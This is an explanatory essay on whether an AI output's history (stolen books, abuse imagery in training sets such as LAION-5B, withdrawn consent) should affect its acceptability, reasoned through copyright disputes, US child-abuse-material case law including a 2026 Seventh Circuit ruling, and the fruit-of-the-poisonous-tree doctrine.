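# Should an AI output's acceptability depend on how the capability behind it was acquired?

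## The question and the stages at which a wrong can enter

A generative AI model can produce text, pictures or sound because a developer trained it on a very large number of existing examples, called training data. Developers license some of this data and collect much of the rest from the open web. Some have also taken books from pirate sites, or photographs of people who never agreed to it. The model's outputs often show no trace of how the data was obtained. Lawyers, engineers and artists disagree about whether the outputs are still less acceptable to make, use, sell or rely on.

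Suppose one developer trains a model only on pictures it has licensed, and another trains a model on pictures it stole. A user sends both models the same request and gets two pictures that are identical to the last pixel. If one picture is still less acceptable than the other, the reason has to lie in how it came about. People often call this kind of defect "taint", meaning a moral or legal flaw that they attribute to a thing because of a wrong in its history.

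The puzzle is older than generative AI. In *What Colour are your bits?* (2004), the computer scientist mskala describes a friend who "performed" John Cage's silent composition *4′33″* by running a software synthesizer for the right length of time with the volume at zero. The friend maintained, as an elaborate joke, that the resulting MP3 was a recording of Cage's piece, while an identical file made by compressing a string of zeroes was not. The essay calls this difference "Colour", a fact about where bits came from that nobody can determine from the bits themselves. Lawyers learn to look for Colour, which computer scientists learn to ignore. mskala usually argues that origin is irrelevant to copyright, but that for child pornography it should matter whether a real child was involved. Many people's intuitions about AI probably shift in a similar way when the training data is a photograph of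 abuse rather than a pirated novel.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) give the machine-learning version of the puzzle in *Position*. They describe an engineering intuition, "output equivalence", that a model counts as compliant if its outputs match those of a model that never saw the bad data. For the sake of argument, they assume a perfect clean-up, so that P₁(y | x) = P₀(y | x) for every input x and output y. Here P₁(y | x) is the probability that the cleaned model gives output y to input x, and P₀(y | x) is the same probability for a model retrained from scratch without the bad data. Because the models match on every input, the puzzle no longer depends on one lucky match. They deny that even this would clear the developer.

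Exact equivalence is an idealisation, but lawful counterparts exist. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) mentions CommonCanvas, an image model that Cornell researchers trained on about 70 million Creative Commons-licensed pictures. The researchers reported that it performed comparably to Stable Diffusion 2, a commercial model, with less than 3% as much data.

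The question is what follows *if* the acquisition was wrong, and some people deny that training without permission is wrong at all. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) describes critics who equate it with theft and defenders who invoke fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. The Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, doubts that "stealing" is the right word and suggests that artists more often have a complaint about free riding. US courts have not settled the matter either. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that one judge accepted training on books but not building a pirate library. Someone who sees no wrong in unlicensed training can still ask the question about images of abuse, where hardly anyone disputes that there was a wrong.

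### Five steps from data to use

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides the making of an AI output into eight stages, starting with a person writing or painting something. Five are enough for tracing a wrong: acquiring the data, training, the finished weights, the output, and its use.

Developers acquire data by scraping websites, downloading ready-made collections, buying licences, or keeping what their own customers type. Some have turned to shadow libraries, pirate sites that hold the full text of books. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that "publicly available" does not mean authorised. The Pile, a collection that several developers have used to train language models, included Wikipedia alongside Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers then filter, clean and merge the material, so a licensed text and a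 pirated one can end up in the same dataset.

Training turns this data into a capability. The models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Changing these numbers changes the network's output for a given input, just as changing the 2 or the 5 in 2x + 5 changes the result for a given x. The numbers start out random. To train a language model, a program takes a passage, has the network predict each next word or word fragment, compares the prediction with what the author wrote, and adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. For example, training on a Jane Austen sentence that begins "There are few people" makes "people" slightly more probable after "There are few". The program repeats this over an immense number of passages, adjusting the same set of numbers each time.

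Those numbers, once training has fixed them, are the model weights. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a company can store, sell or publish them like any other file. Whether they contain copies of the training data is disputed. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that the model holds no copy, while rights holders pointed to models that had reproduced works almost word for word. The Office declined to give one answer for all models. Its test, as quoted in the law firm Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is whether the model "has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression". Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained new models from them, so a company can build on weights without gathering any of the original data.

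When a user sends a request, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, the system picks one of the more likely candidates, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The developer may have deleted the training files long before the request.

Then somebody uses the output, perhaps by printing or selling a picture or acting on medical advice. Developers can also use outputs to train another model, which starts the stages again. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Even if the teacher's developer stole its training data, the student's developer may never have handled the stolen files.

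### Where each kind of wrong comes in

Wrongful data is training data that was stolen, that records abuse, or that was taken without the necessary consent. These wrongs enter at different stages.

Theft is a wrong that enters at acquisition. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that an infringement is complete at the unlicensed download, which they label t = 0, and that nothing the developer does afterwards can undo it. A thief who returns the goods may get a lighter sentence but has still stolen them. They also count training as a further infringement and the weights as a continuing copy, but both claims are much more contested than the one about the download.

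With child sexual abuse material (CSAM, the term now preferred to "child pornography"), the worst wrong happens before any developer is involved, when someone abuses a child and records it. A developer who collects the recording commits a separate wrong by holding and perhaps spreading it. Developers can also collect such material unintentionally. LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web, began as some 50 billion image–text pairs, too many for staff to check, so its compilers relied on automated tests to remove illegal content.

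It is harder to say at which stage a lack of consent becomes a wrong. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses Clearview AI, a company that built a face-recognition tool for police and governments from billions of photographs, which it gathered from social media and other sites without telling the people in them. In that case the wrong enters at acquisition. The paper also imagines a voice actor who agrees to make recordings for audiobooks, only for the model trained on them to produce hate speech in the actor's voice. The actor had permitted everything up to that output. In a third case, a person consents and later withdraws. The developer can delete the recording or photograph, but its influence stays in the weights, and only complete retraining would come close to removing it. The developer acquired this data rightfully, and the problem begins when it keeps the weights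 after consent is withdrawn.

### Three questions inside "acceptable"

A person who asks whether an output is acceptable might want to know whether it is lawful to hold or sell, whether it is morally permissible to make or use, or whether it is true or a good example of its kind, and these questions can have different answers.

Law and morality diverge over credit, for instance. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) examines creative workers' common demand for consent, credit and compensation from AI companies. Earlier research cited in the paper found that creators were willing to give up some pay for attribution. US law gives them no enforceable right to attribution, so a developer could satisfy the law and still leave an artist with a reasonable moral complaint. Conversely, training a commercial model on data released only for research may breach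 a contract even where no copyright exists, but it isn't obvious that a member of the public who later asks that model for a recipe does anything wrong.

Whether an output is true depends even less on how the capability behind it was acquired. mskala gives the example of the US Naval Observatory, which published sunrise times with a warning that they were not suitable for use in court. Nobody doubted the figures, but a court wanted them from an expert witness, so their source affected their legal standing and not their accuracy. Similarly, a correct statement about a drug's side effects stays correct however the developer obtained its pharmacology textbooks. How a capability was acquired can still be evidence of its reliability, because poor data tends to give poor answers, but stealing a textbook doesn't make its contents less accurate. The matter is less clear for pictures, because some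 people think the way an artwork came about is part of how good it is.

### Three views

The inheritance view holds that an output carries any wrong done in acquiring the capability behind it. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) describe a "blood diamond effect" in which every application of a model trained on a tainted dataset bears a burden from it, much as a beautiful jewel can come from a mine that funded a war. They illustrate this with computer-generated art because it looks so harmless. Utsunomiya and colleagues defend a related legal view when they write that compliance "hinges on data lineage, not the outputs". They are mainly concerned with the developer's liability, which is a narrower matter than a defect in each output. They come closest to full inheritance when they argue that the value of the stolen works persists in the weights, so a remedy may have to reach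 the model itself.

On the separation view, the wrong belongs to the wrongdoer, and people should judge the output by its own features. A court can still fine the developer, compensate the authors and send someone to prison without treating a correct answer as defective. *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI* (2023) applies this idea to users, and finds it unfair to consider the lawfulness of the training data when deciding whether one person's work, made with a public AI tool, deserves copyright. The legal scholar Matthew Sag makes a related argument about developers. He calls it "a bit churlish" to fault a company for using shadowy sources if nobody would supply the texts without a contract forbidding an otherwise legitimate use. Desai and Riedl quote and dispute this passage in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024).

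On the conditional view, the history counts only under certain conditions, and defenders of the view differ over which. One possible condition is that the harm to the victim continues. Another is that letting developers keep what they gained would encourage them to repeat the wrong, which a person can accept without objecting to the output itself. A third is that the developer knew about the wrong. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office thinks knowing use of pirated works should count against fair use "without being determinative". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, has urged a New York court to let it weigh "heavily" in the pending litigation against OpenAI.

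A person can take different views at different stages. They might think that stolen data taints the weights, which the developer still owns and profits from, but not an answer a patient received last year.

### A thousand stolen works

Take a model that handles both text and pictures. Its developer trained it on 1,000,000 licensed works and 1,000 stolen ones, so the stolen works make up about 0.1% of the total. "Stolen" means that the developer copied them without permission from a source that had no right to offer them, and that doing so was wrong. The model produces three outputs:

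- (a) a near copy of one of the stolen pictures;
- (b) a new picture in the same artist's style;
- (c) a correct answer to a medical question.

Someone holding any of the three views can object to output (a). A defender of separation can object because the picture itself is a near copy, and could still object if the developer had held a licence that covered training but not reproduction. Disapproval of (a) is therefore weak evidence that a person believes in taint.

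Output (b) copies no particular work. Kyi and colleagues distinguish a work's content (the objects and concepts in it) from its style (how the artist expresses them), and (b) takes only the style. A human imitator might have painted it after an afternoon in a gallery. The artist may still feel the loss more keenly than with (a), because a style available on demand competes with all of the artist's work rather than with one picture.

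Output (c) is true and resembles none of the stolen works. If it is less acceptable than the same words from a fully licensed model, only its history can explain why. The example leaves open whether any of the thousand stolen works was a medical text. If none was, the model would probably have given the same answer without them. That could settle the case on some versions of the conditional view but would make no difference on a strict inheritance view.

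## Harm in the making and harm in the thing made

If only its history can make a correct medical answer less acceptable, the clearest comparison is US law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where courts already treat similar-looking material differently because of how it was made. The courts separate two kinds of harm, either of which can occur without the other. Production harm is done to someone in the course of making a thing, as when a film crew injures a stuntman. Content harm is done by what a thing shows, says or enables once it exists, as when a biography libels someone.

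The distinction matters in court because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including pictures and films. A government generally can't ban speech for its content unless it belongs to one of a few unprotected categories, such as obscenity. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury can decide all of this by looking at the work and considering its audience, without asking what happened to anyone during filming.

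### From a Manhattan bookshop to virtual images

Paul Ferber, who ran a bookshop in Manhattan, sold two films to an undercover police officer. New York prosecuted him under one law that covered only obscene material and another that covered any visual depiction of sexual conduct by a child under sixteen. The jury acquitted him of the obscenity charges and convicted him of the others. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could punish someone for selling such films without proving that they were obscene.

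Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, thought the obscenity test used the wrong criteria. He wrote that a film's appeal to the average viewer's prurient interest "bears no connection to the issue of whether a child has been" harmed in making it. A film can have serious artistic value and still have required the abuse of a child.

White's main reasons link selling the film to harming the child. The film is a permanent record of the abuse, and its circulation makes the child's injury worse. The opinion quotes a legal scholar's description of a victim who "must go through life knowing that the recording is circulating". Sales also give producers a financial motive. Police can reach sellers more easily than producers, because producers work in secret while sellers have to find customers. The Court therefore thought that eliminating the market might be the only practical way to stop production.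 A ban would also do little to limit expression, because a film-maker with a serious purpose could hire an adult who looked younger.

White added an argument that is useful for thinking about AI. If the laws against making these films worked perfectly, nobody would have any to sell. A ban on selling them therefore suppresses only films that would not exist if everyone had obeyed those laws.

The next case concerned possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court had held that a state can't punish someone merely for keeping obscene films at home, since it has no business controlling a person's private thoughts. Clyde Osborne relied on that decision after police found four photographs in his home in Columbus, Ohio. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court answered that Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures, and had no paternalistic interest in Osborne's mind. Punishing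 possession reduces demand, and it encourages owners to destroy recordings that would otherwise haunt the victims for years. (Osborne still won a new trial, because the judge's instructions left it unclear whether the jury had found every element of the crime.)

The Court in *Osborne* also mentioned evidence that abusers show such pictures to other children to persuade them to take part. This is a content harm and, unlike the other reasons, it might apply equally to a convincing picture of a child who never existed.

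Congress acted on that thought in 1996 by extending the federal ban to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including pictures made with youthful-looking adults or by computer. The government defended the law by arguing that virtual images were practically indistinguishable from the material in *Ferber*. The Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It read *Ferber*'s judgment about child pornography as "based upon how it was made, not on what it communicated". The Court reasoned that a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", so it lacks a "proximate link" to a crime in its making.

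The government's remaining arguments did not depend on how the images were made. It warned that abusers could use the images to seduce children and that viewing them would encourage abusers to commit abuse. The Court replied that any such harm depended on a later crime by someone else. The government also said that virtual and real images belonged to one market, so it had to suppress both. The Court found this implausible, because few producers would risk prison by abusing real children if computer images would satisfy their customers. Finally, the government worried that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a given picture was real. The Court answered that the First Amendment does not let the government ban lawful speech because it resembles unlawful speech.

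Two identical images can have different legal positions if one is a photograph of a real child and the other isn't. This is a clear example of the law depending on mskala's "Colour". The Court decided only that Congress could not ban a broad class of images made without real children, which included scenes from respectable films with adult actors. Its ruling doesn't imply that the virtual image is morally acceptable.

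The 2002 reading of *Ferber* also slightly simplifies the original. White limited the category to works that visually depict sexual conduct by children, and he cited earlier cases in which protection depended on the content of the speech. To fall within the category, a picture must therefore meet conditions on both how it was made and what it shows. An abuser's landscape photographs are outside it, even if he sells them to fund his crimes.

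### Why a crime in the making may not be enough

The same reasoning might seem to cover any film of a crime committed for the camera. Dogfighting is illegal in all fifty states. Robert Stevens sold videos of pit bulls fighting, and a jury convicted him under a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The government asked the Supreme Court to add such depictions to the categories of speech the First Amendment doesn't protect, arguing that they had little value and did great harm.

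In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court refused, with one justice dissenting, to treat depictions of animal cruelty as a new category of unprotected speech. The existing categories, such as defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct, are historical, and judges may not add to them by weighing the value of speech against its harm to society. Americans had banned cruelty to animals since colonial times, but the Court found no similar tradition of banning depictions of it. The statute was also far too broad. It covered depictions of an animal being wounded or killed if that act was illegal where the depiction was sold. Since hunting is illegal in the District of Columbia, the statute could have applied to an ordinary hunting magazine sold there.

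The justices had to explain this, because the 1982 decision looks much like a weighing of value against harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a post on a legal blog, quotes their answer that the market for child pornography was "intrinsically related" to the abuse and so was an integral part of an existing crime. The Court left open whether a narrower law against videos of extreme cruelty would survive, and the post's author would defend such a law by the same market argument. The market argument seems the right part of the reasoning to borrow, because people who torture animals for paying viewers do have an economic motive, whereas a dog can't be distressed by knowing that a recording is circulating.

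### Generated images kept at home

On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these precedents to a generative model. According to the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, to produce obscene images of children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such images, and with transferring them to someone under sixteen. Congress passed the relevant obscenity law in 2003, the year after *Free Speech Coalition*, and it applies even if the child in the picture does not exist.

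The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, so it was the only charge on appeal. The government conceded that the images depicted no actual child and could not be linked to one. This took the case outside *Ferber* and *Osborne*, which are about protecting real children. The judges had to decide whether the law should treat obscene images of no real child like other obscene material, which *Stanley* allows people to keep at home.

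The judges held that the law was unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's possession of the images in his own home, and their decision rested as much on the privacy of the home as on the absence of a victim. The government had argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real recordings and hamper prosecutions. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. They had "some misgivings" about following a decision from a time of much cruder imaging technology, but thought that only the Supreme Court could revise it. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor still stand, so prosecutors may still convict him for making and sending the same images.

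Judge Lee, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, that raised a point the government had not argued. The 2002 decision assumed that making a virtual image harms no real child, but researchers have since found CSAM in a major dataset used to train image models. Demand for generated images might therefore increase demand for real recordings to train on, which would revive many of the concerns in *Osborne*. Lee and Kolar did not decide the point, because the record was too thin. The government's concession probably also weakened the argument from training data, which is hard to make if nobody can link an image to an actual child.

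### What researchers found in LAION-5B

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images. According to Amped Software (2026), a company that makes forensic imaging tools, a Stanford study in 2023 found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in the dataset, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it down. Other people had already made copies, according to the Stanford scholar Riana Pfefferkorn in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024), and presumably still have them.

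LAION-5B consists of links and captions, so a person can have a copy without having the images. A developer who follows the links to collect training images acquires any that are still available. Pfefferkorn thinks that surely not everyone who downloaded or shared the dataset is culpable under existing law.

The suspected instances made up fewer than one in a million of LAION-5B's more than five billion entries. In January 2026, according to Amped Software, Amazon also discovered a high volume of CSAM in its own training data and did not know where it was coming from.

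### Testing the training data and the picture separately

Pfefferkorn sorts computer-generated images into three categories under the federal child pornography statute. Her scheme is useful because it separates questions about the model's training data from questions about the resulting picture.

| Category | What a court has to find out | Pfefferkorn's view of First Amendment protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
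| Abuse-trained | Did the training data include recordings of real abuse? | Probably unprotected |
| Photorealistic | Would an ordinary viewer take the picture for a photograph of a real child? | Probably protected, if it is neither abuse-trained nor of an identifiable child |
| Depicting an identifiable child | Is a real child recognisable in the picture? | Unprotected in most courts that have ruled |

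A single image can belong to all three rows. A government can generally ban an obscene image whichever row it belongs to. Pfefferkorn said the closest question concerned obscene, wholly virtual images that someone generates and keeps at home. The Seventh Circuit has now answered it in Anderegg's favour.

The row on identifiable children complicates the idea that only production harm counts. A person can make such a picture from an innocent photograph without abusing anyone, but what the picture shows then harms the child's reputation, feelings and privacy. This is content harm to a particular victim, yet several federal appeals courts have put these pictures outside the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit disagreed where no recording of abuse was used to make the picture, but upheld the conviction before it because of the harm to the child. Most of these judges seem to care about whether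 a real child suffers, and production is the most obvious way that can happen, though not the only one.

For abuse-trained images, Pfefferkorn argues from harm in the making. Her argument can be laid out like this:

1. A government may ban an image that is closely linked to the abuse of a real child, either because circulation renews the harm or because trade encourages more abuse.
2. Generating an abuse-trained image depends on a training set that contains recordings of real abuse.
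3. The continued circulation of those recordings harms the children in them again.
4. If people trade in recordings in order to train models, that trade gives others a reason to produce more.
5. So abuse-trained images are closely linked to real abuse, and a government may ban them.

Premises 3 and 4 are alternatives, and the argument needs only one of them. Pfefferkorn says only that making these images "arguably" creates victims, and she makes the market premise conditional on evidence that such a trade exists. Premise 1 comes more or less directly from the Supreme Court.

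The argument is strongest when someone deliberately trains a model on recordings of abuse to produce more such material. Pfefferkorn cites some evidence that online groups had retrained models in this way, sometimes on pictures of known victims. These people look for recordings, keep them and may pass them on. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) also lists training on CSAM among the ways synthetic images can victimise real children again. A victim who learns that someone is using a recording of their abuse to generate more abuse imagery has good reason to feel that the abuse hasn't ended.

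A general-purpose model trained on something like LAION-5B is a harder case. A child whose picture is one of five billion is as exposed to anyone who opens that file as a child whose picture is one of ten, so the dataset's size does not reduce the renewed harm in premise 3. But that harm occurs when people copy the dataset and fetch the pictures, and a new image that reproduces none of them doesn't circulate them any further. Premise 3 therefore gives a strong reason to purge the dataset, and a weaker one to object to each picture that a model later generates.

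The tiny share weakens Premise 2 more. "Depends on" could mean only that the recordings were somewhere in the training set, or that the model couldn't have made the image without them. White's argument about perfectly effective laws helps to show the difference. If everyone had obeyed the laws against abusing children, the films in *Ferber* would not exist. LAION-5B would still exist, with about 3,000 fewer entries, and a model trained on it would probably draw a lighthouse just as well. A ban on all of that model's outputs would therefore suppress a great deal that would have existed in a law-abiding world. A model built mainly from abuse recordings is much more like the films. Measuring what a few files contribute to a model is a separate technical problem, and they may matter more to some outputs than their number suggests.

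The market premise looks weakest for data that a developer gathered by accident. A program that copies billions of web pages pays nobody for the illegal ones, the developer would rather not have them, and an abuser would not expect to profit from being scraped. The premise looks stronger for a buyer who wants recordings for training, which is the possibility that worried Lee and Kolar. Even then, it is uncertain whether training would raise or lower demand for real recordings. The Supreme Court thought in 2002 that convincing substitutes would drive real recordings out of the market, and a trained model can supply substitutes indefinitely. But if each new model needs fresh recordings, making the substitutes creates demand for real ones. The judges had no evidence on this, and Pfefferkorn offers the market premise only as something that evidence might one day support.

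A user may not know that the model learned from recordings of abuse. The image that user generates could be legally unprotected even though the user is innocent. In *Ferber*, the films were unprotected whatever the defendant knew, but the Court still required some knowledge on his part before a state could convict. Pfefferkorn would want any new law on abuse-trained models to exempt people who neither knew nor had reason to know about the training data. A user's ignorance does not undo the harm to the recorded children, but it makes it odd to call that user a customer for recordings of abuse. Ordinary users may still add to the demand for a model, which raises questions about complicity.

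Pfefferkorn also asks about pictures that have nothing to do with children or sex but come from a model trained on abuse material. She calls this a new conundrum and leaves it unsolved, partly because she thinks the practical problem of what to do with the images is more pressing. Existing cases offer a prosecutor very little support. A picture of a lighthouse from such a model falls outside the category of unprotected speech for the same reason the abuser's landscape photographs do.

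### Regulating the model itself

A legislature might do better to target the model than each picture. Pfefferkorn found that federal law, as of early 2024, appeared not to cover possessing or sharing a model trained on recordings of abuse, because a model's files are not images. She suggested a narrow offence of knowingly misusing such tools, and thought the offence might survive a constitutional challenge because the model, like the images, has a proximate link to the original crimes.

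British legislators have put more weight on content and purpose. Since 1994 English law has applied to "pseudo-photographs" of children, images that merely appear to be photographs, so a prosecutor need not prove that a real child was involved. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Because that definition depends on the tool's purpose, someone could commit the offence with a model trained entirely on lawful pictures, and a general-purpose model would not be covered merely because its training data included a few illegal files. Pfefferkorn's proposal starts from the training data, so it would cover rather different models.

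### Records and depictions

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel draws a distinction that bears on how far the American reasoning extends. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026), he argues that photographs and videos record events, whereas deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures, here of real people in sexual situations) only depict them. Reasons for regulating records do not necessarily justify regulating depictions. Sobel thinks courts have sometimes avoided this difficulty by pretending that a fictional depiction is a factual record.

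Jacob Noti-Victor, reviewing an earlier draft for the law site Jotwell in 2025, explains that Sobel borrows from Charles Sanders Peirce, a philosopher who studied signs. In Peirce's terms, a photograph is an "index", which points to something that happened, and a drawing is an "icon", which only resembles something. Sobel compares deepfakes with written sexual fantasies about real people, which the First Amendment generally protects however disturbing they are. If neither is presented as a record of an event, it is hard to explain why a state may ban the picture but not the text. One answer is that a realistic picture is much more harmful. Sobel still thinks legislatures are right to target pornographic deepfakes, but wants them to admit that they are banning an outrageous depiction.

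This complicates the row of Pfefferkorn's scheme that covers identifiable children. Judges say that a doctored picture harms a real child as a photograph of abuse does, and they are probably right that it harms the child. But the picture doesn't record anything that happened, so the reasoning in *Ferber* about a permanent record doesn't apply. The case for banning it has to rest on the harm it does to the child now.

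Images from a model trained on abuse material are a harder case, because the training files are records of actual abuse, while the output is a depiction. Someone might reply that the output is a trace of the files, as a photograph is a trace of an event, but I don't think the comparison helps much with most outputs.

A photograph exposes the victim because viewers can see what happened to that particular person, and nobody can see this in a generated picture that blends the influence of millions of other pictures. The exception is an output that reproduces a training file almost exactly. It records the abuse just as the original did, so a court could apply *Ferber* to it without a theory about training data.

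### Prolonging, recording or rewarding the harm

The American cases suggest a test for other things made through harm: does the thing prolong, record or reward that harm? A photograph of child abuse does all three, since it hurts the victim again as it circulates, records the crime, and earns money for people who may commit more. A wholly virtual image does none of these because nobody was harmed in making it. Its content may still do harm, but that calls for a different argument.

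The test is broader than American constitutional law. Selling a commercial dogfighting video rewards the cruelty it records, but the Supreme Court refused to add such videos to the categories of speech the First Amendment doesn't protect. That refusal reflects how reluctant American judges are to let governments punish speech. This concern doesn't apply to a person deciding whether to buy the video, who could reasonably refuse because the money would pay for another fight.

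The test separates the outputs of the model trained on a thousand stolen works fairly well. The near copy can prolong the artist's loss by substituting for the original, though it does not record the theft as a photograph records abuse. The new picture in the same style might also prolong the loss if buyers choose it over the artist's own work, but a lawfully trained model could cause the same loss. The medical answer neither records nor prolongs any harm. It could be tied to the theft only through reward, because the user pays a subscription and the developer learns that stealing books was worth it.

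A defender of the inheritance view will find this test too lenient. Under it, a wrong that has ended gives no reason to reject its results if it left no record and no longer benefits anyone. The CSAM cases can't settle this disagreement, because the recordings in them were still hurting the children they showed.

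## Evidence derived from an illegal search

An illegal police search is usually over long before the trial, unlike the harm in the child abuse cases, and what the officers found is often reliable evidence. American courts still exclude much of it, so the law of evidence is a better source than *Ferber* for the idea that a wrong can make its results unacceptable even after it has ended.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but does not specify what should happen to evidence that officers obtain by violating it. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors could not use such evidence at trial against the person whose rights the officers violated. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended this "exclusionary rule" to state courts.

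### From the key to the locker

*Tainted fruit*, Federman's article for privacy professionals, gives the example of police who search a suspect's home illegally and find the key to a gym locker that contains evidence of a crime. If a judge excluded only the key, the officers could leave it at the station and bring the contents of the locker to court. The judge would therefore probably exclude the contents too. Lawyers call the illegal search the poisonous tree and the contents of the locker its fruit.

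The Supreme Court developed this idea over four decades. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers raided a company's office without authority and took its papers. A judge made the officers return the papers, but they had already photographed them, and prosecutors used what they had learned to demand the originals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could not use illegally acquired evidence "at all", even as a lead. He added that prosecutors could still prove the same facts if they learned of them from an independent source.

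*Nardone v. United States* (1939) concerned telephone taps that broke a federal statute. The Court held that the accused must have a chance to show that a substantial part of the case against them came from the taps. Justice Felix Frankfurter coined the phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" in that opinion. He also accepted that the link between the wrong and the evidence might be too weak to matter.

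The U.S. Supreme Court combined both ideas in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), which extended exclusion to the indirect as well as the direct products of an illegal search. Federal agents in San Francisco had arrested James Toy illegally. Toy told them about Johnny Yee, who surrendered some heroin and said it had come from Toy and a man he knew only as "Sea Dog", whom Toy then identified as Wong Sun. The Court suppressed both Toy's statement and the heroin it led to, as 99% Invisible's *The Poisonous Tree* (2018) recounts.

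The agents had also arrested Wong Sun illegally, but several days after his release he returned voluntarily and made a statement. Landynski explains in *Wong Sun v. United States*, a short reference article on the case, that his voluntary return dissipated the taint, so the statement was admissible. The Court also allowed prosecutors to use the heroin against Wong Sun, because seizing it from Yee had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy. The same heroin was inadmissible against the other defendant, a difference that nothing about the heroin itself could explain.

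### Where the rule stops

Courts admit evidence from an independent source, meaning a lawful route by which the police actually obtained it and which did not depend on the illegal search. The leading case is *Murray v. United States* (1988). Federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, left, and came back with a warrant. They had not told the magistrate about the break-in. The Court held that the bales were admissible if what the agents saw had neither prompted them to seek the warrant nor influenced the magistrate's decision to grant it.

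Inevitable discovery is the hypothetical version of the same exception. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective persuaded a murder suspect to lead police to a child's body, violating the suspect's right to have his lawyer present. About 200 volunteers had already been searching the area. The Court admitted the evidence because the searchers would have found the body anyway, and it required the prosecution to show that this was more likely than not. In the locker example, the police would have to show that they *would* have opened the locker lawfully, not just that they *could* have applied for a warrant.

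Under the attenuation doctrine, a court can admit evidence that resulted from police misconduct if the connection between the two is remote enough. *Brown v. Illinois* (1975) set out the main factors: how much time passed, what happened in between, and how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was. Chicago detectives had arrested Brown without probable cause, and he made a statement within two hours. The Court held that reading him his rights had not been enough to break the link. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer found drugs only minutes after an illegal stop. In between, he had learned that Strieff was already wanted on a traffic warrant, and a divided Court held that this was enough to break the link.

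The good-faith exception depends on whether the officer acted reasonably, not on how the illegal search led to the evidence. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued. The Court admitted the evidence because excluding it would not change how careful officers behave.

Only a person whose own rights were violated by the search may ask a court to exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working with the US tax authority took a banker's briefcase without his knowledge so that officials could photograph the documents inside. The documents led officials to a second bank, in Florida, from which they subpoenaed a loan guarantee agreement. Prosecutors used the agreement against Payner, one of the banker's customers. Payner could not have it excluded because the briefcase wasn't his.

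### Why courts exclude true evidence

None of these cases turned on whether the evidence was accurate. Toy's heroin was heroin, and the gun that police find in an illegal search is often the most reliable exhibit in the case. (Courts also exclude confessions that police have beaten out of suspects, and there unreliability is part of the reason.)

The rule has other limits that the word "poisonous" doesn't suggest. It prevents prosecutors from using the evidence to prove guilt at the trial of the person whose rights the search violated. They may still use it to contradict that person's testimony, or to question witnesses before a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring charges. In a civil case, *United States v. Janis* (1976), the Court let the federal tax authority use records that state police had seized illegally.

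American judges have given two main justifications for excluding illegally seized evidence. One is deterrence, since officers have less reason to search illegally if they know the search will not help to convict anyone. The other is judicial integrity, the idea that a court that convicts people on such evidence takes part in the illegality. The Supreme Court relied on both in *Elkins v. United States* (1960).

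Deterring police misconduct and protecting a court's integrity can call for very different results. Excluding evidence from officers who acted reasonably, as in *Leon*, does very little to deter misconduct. A court worried about its own integrity would have more reason to exclude that evidence, because the search was still illegal. It should also be very uncomfortable with evidence that officials traced through a stolen briefcase, as in *Payner*, whoever owned the briefcase. U.S. courts have largely adopted the deterrence rationale, and in *Davis v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court called deterrence the exclusionary rule's sole purpose.

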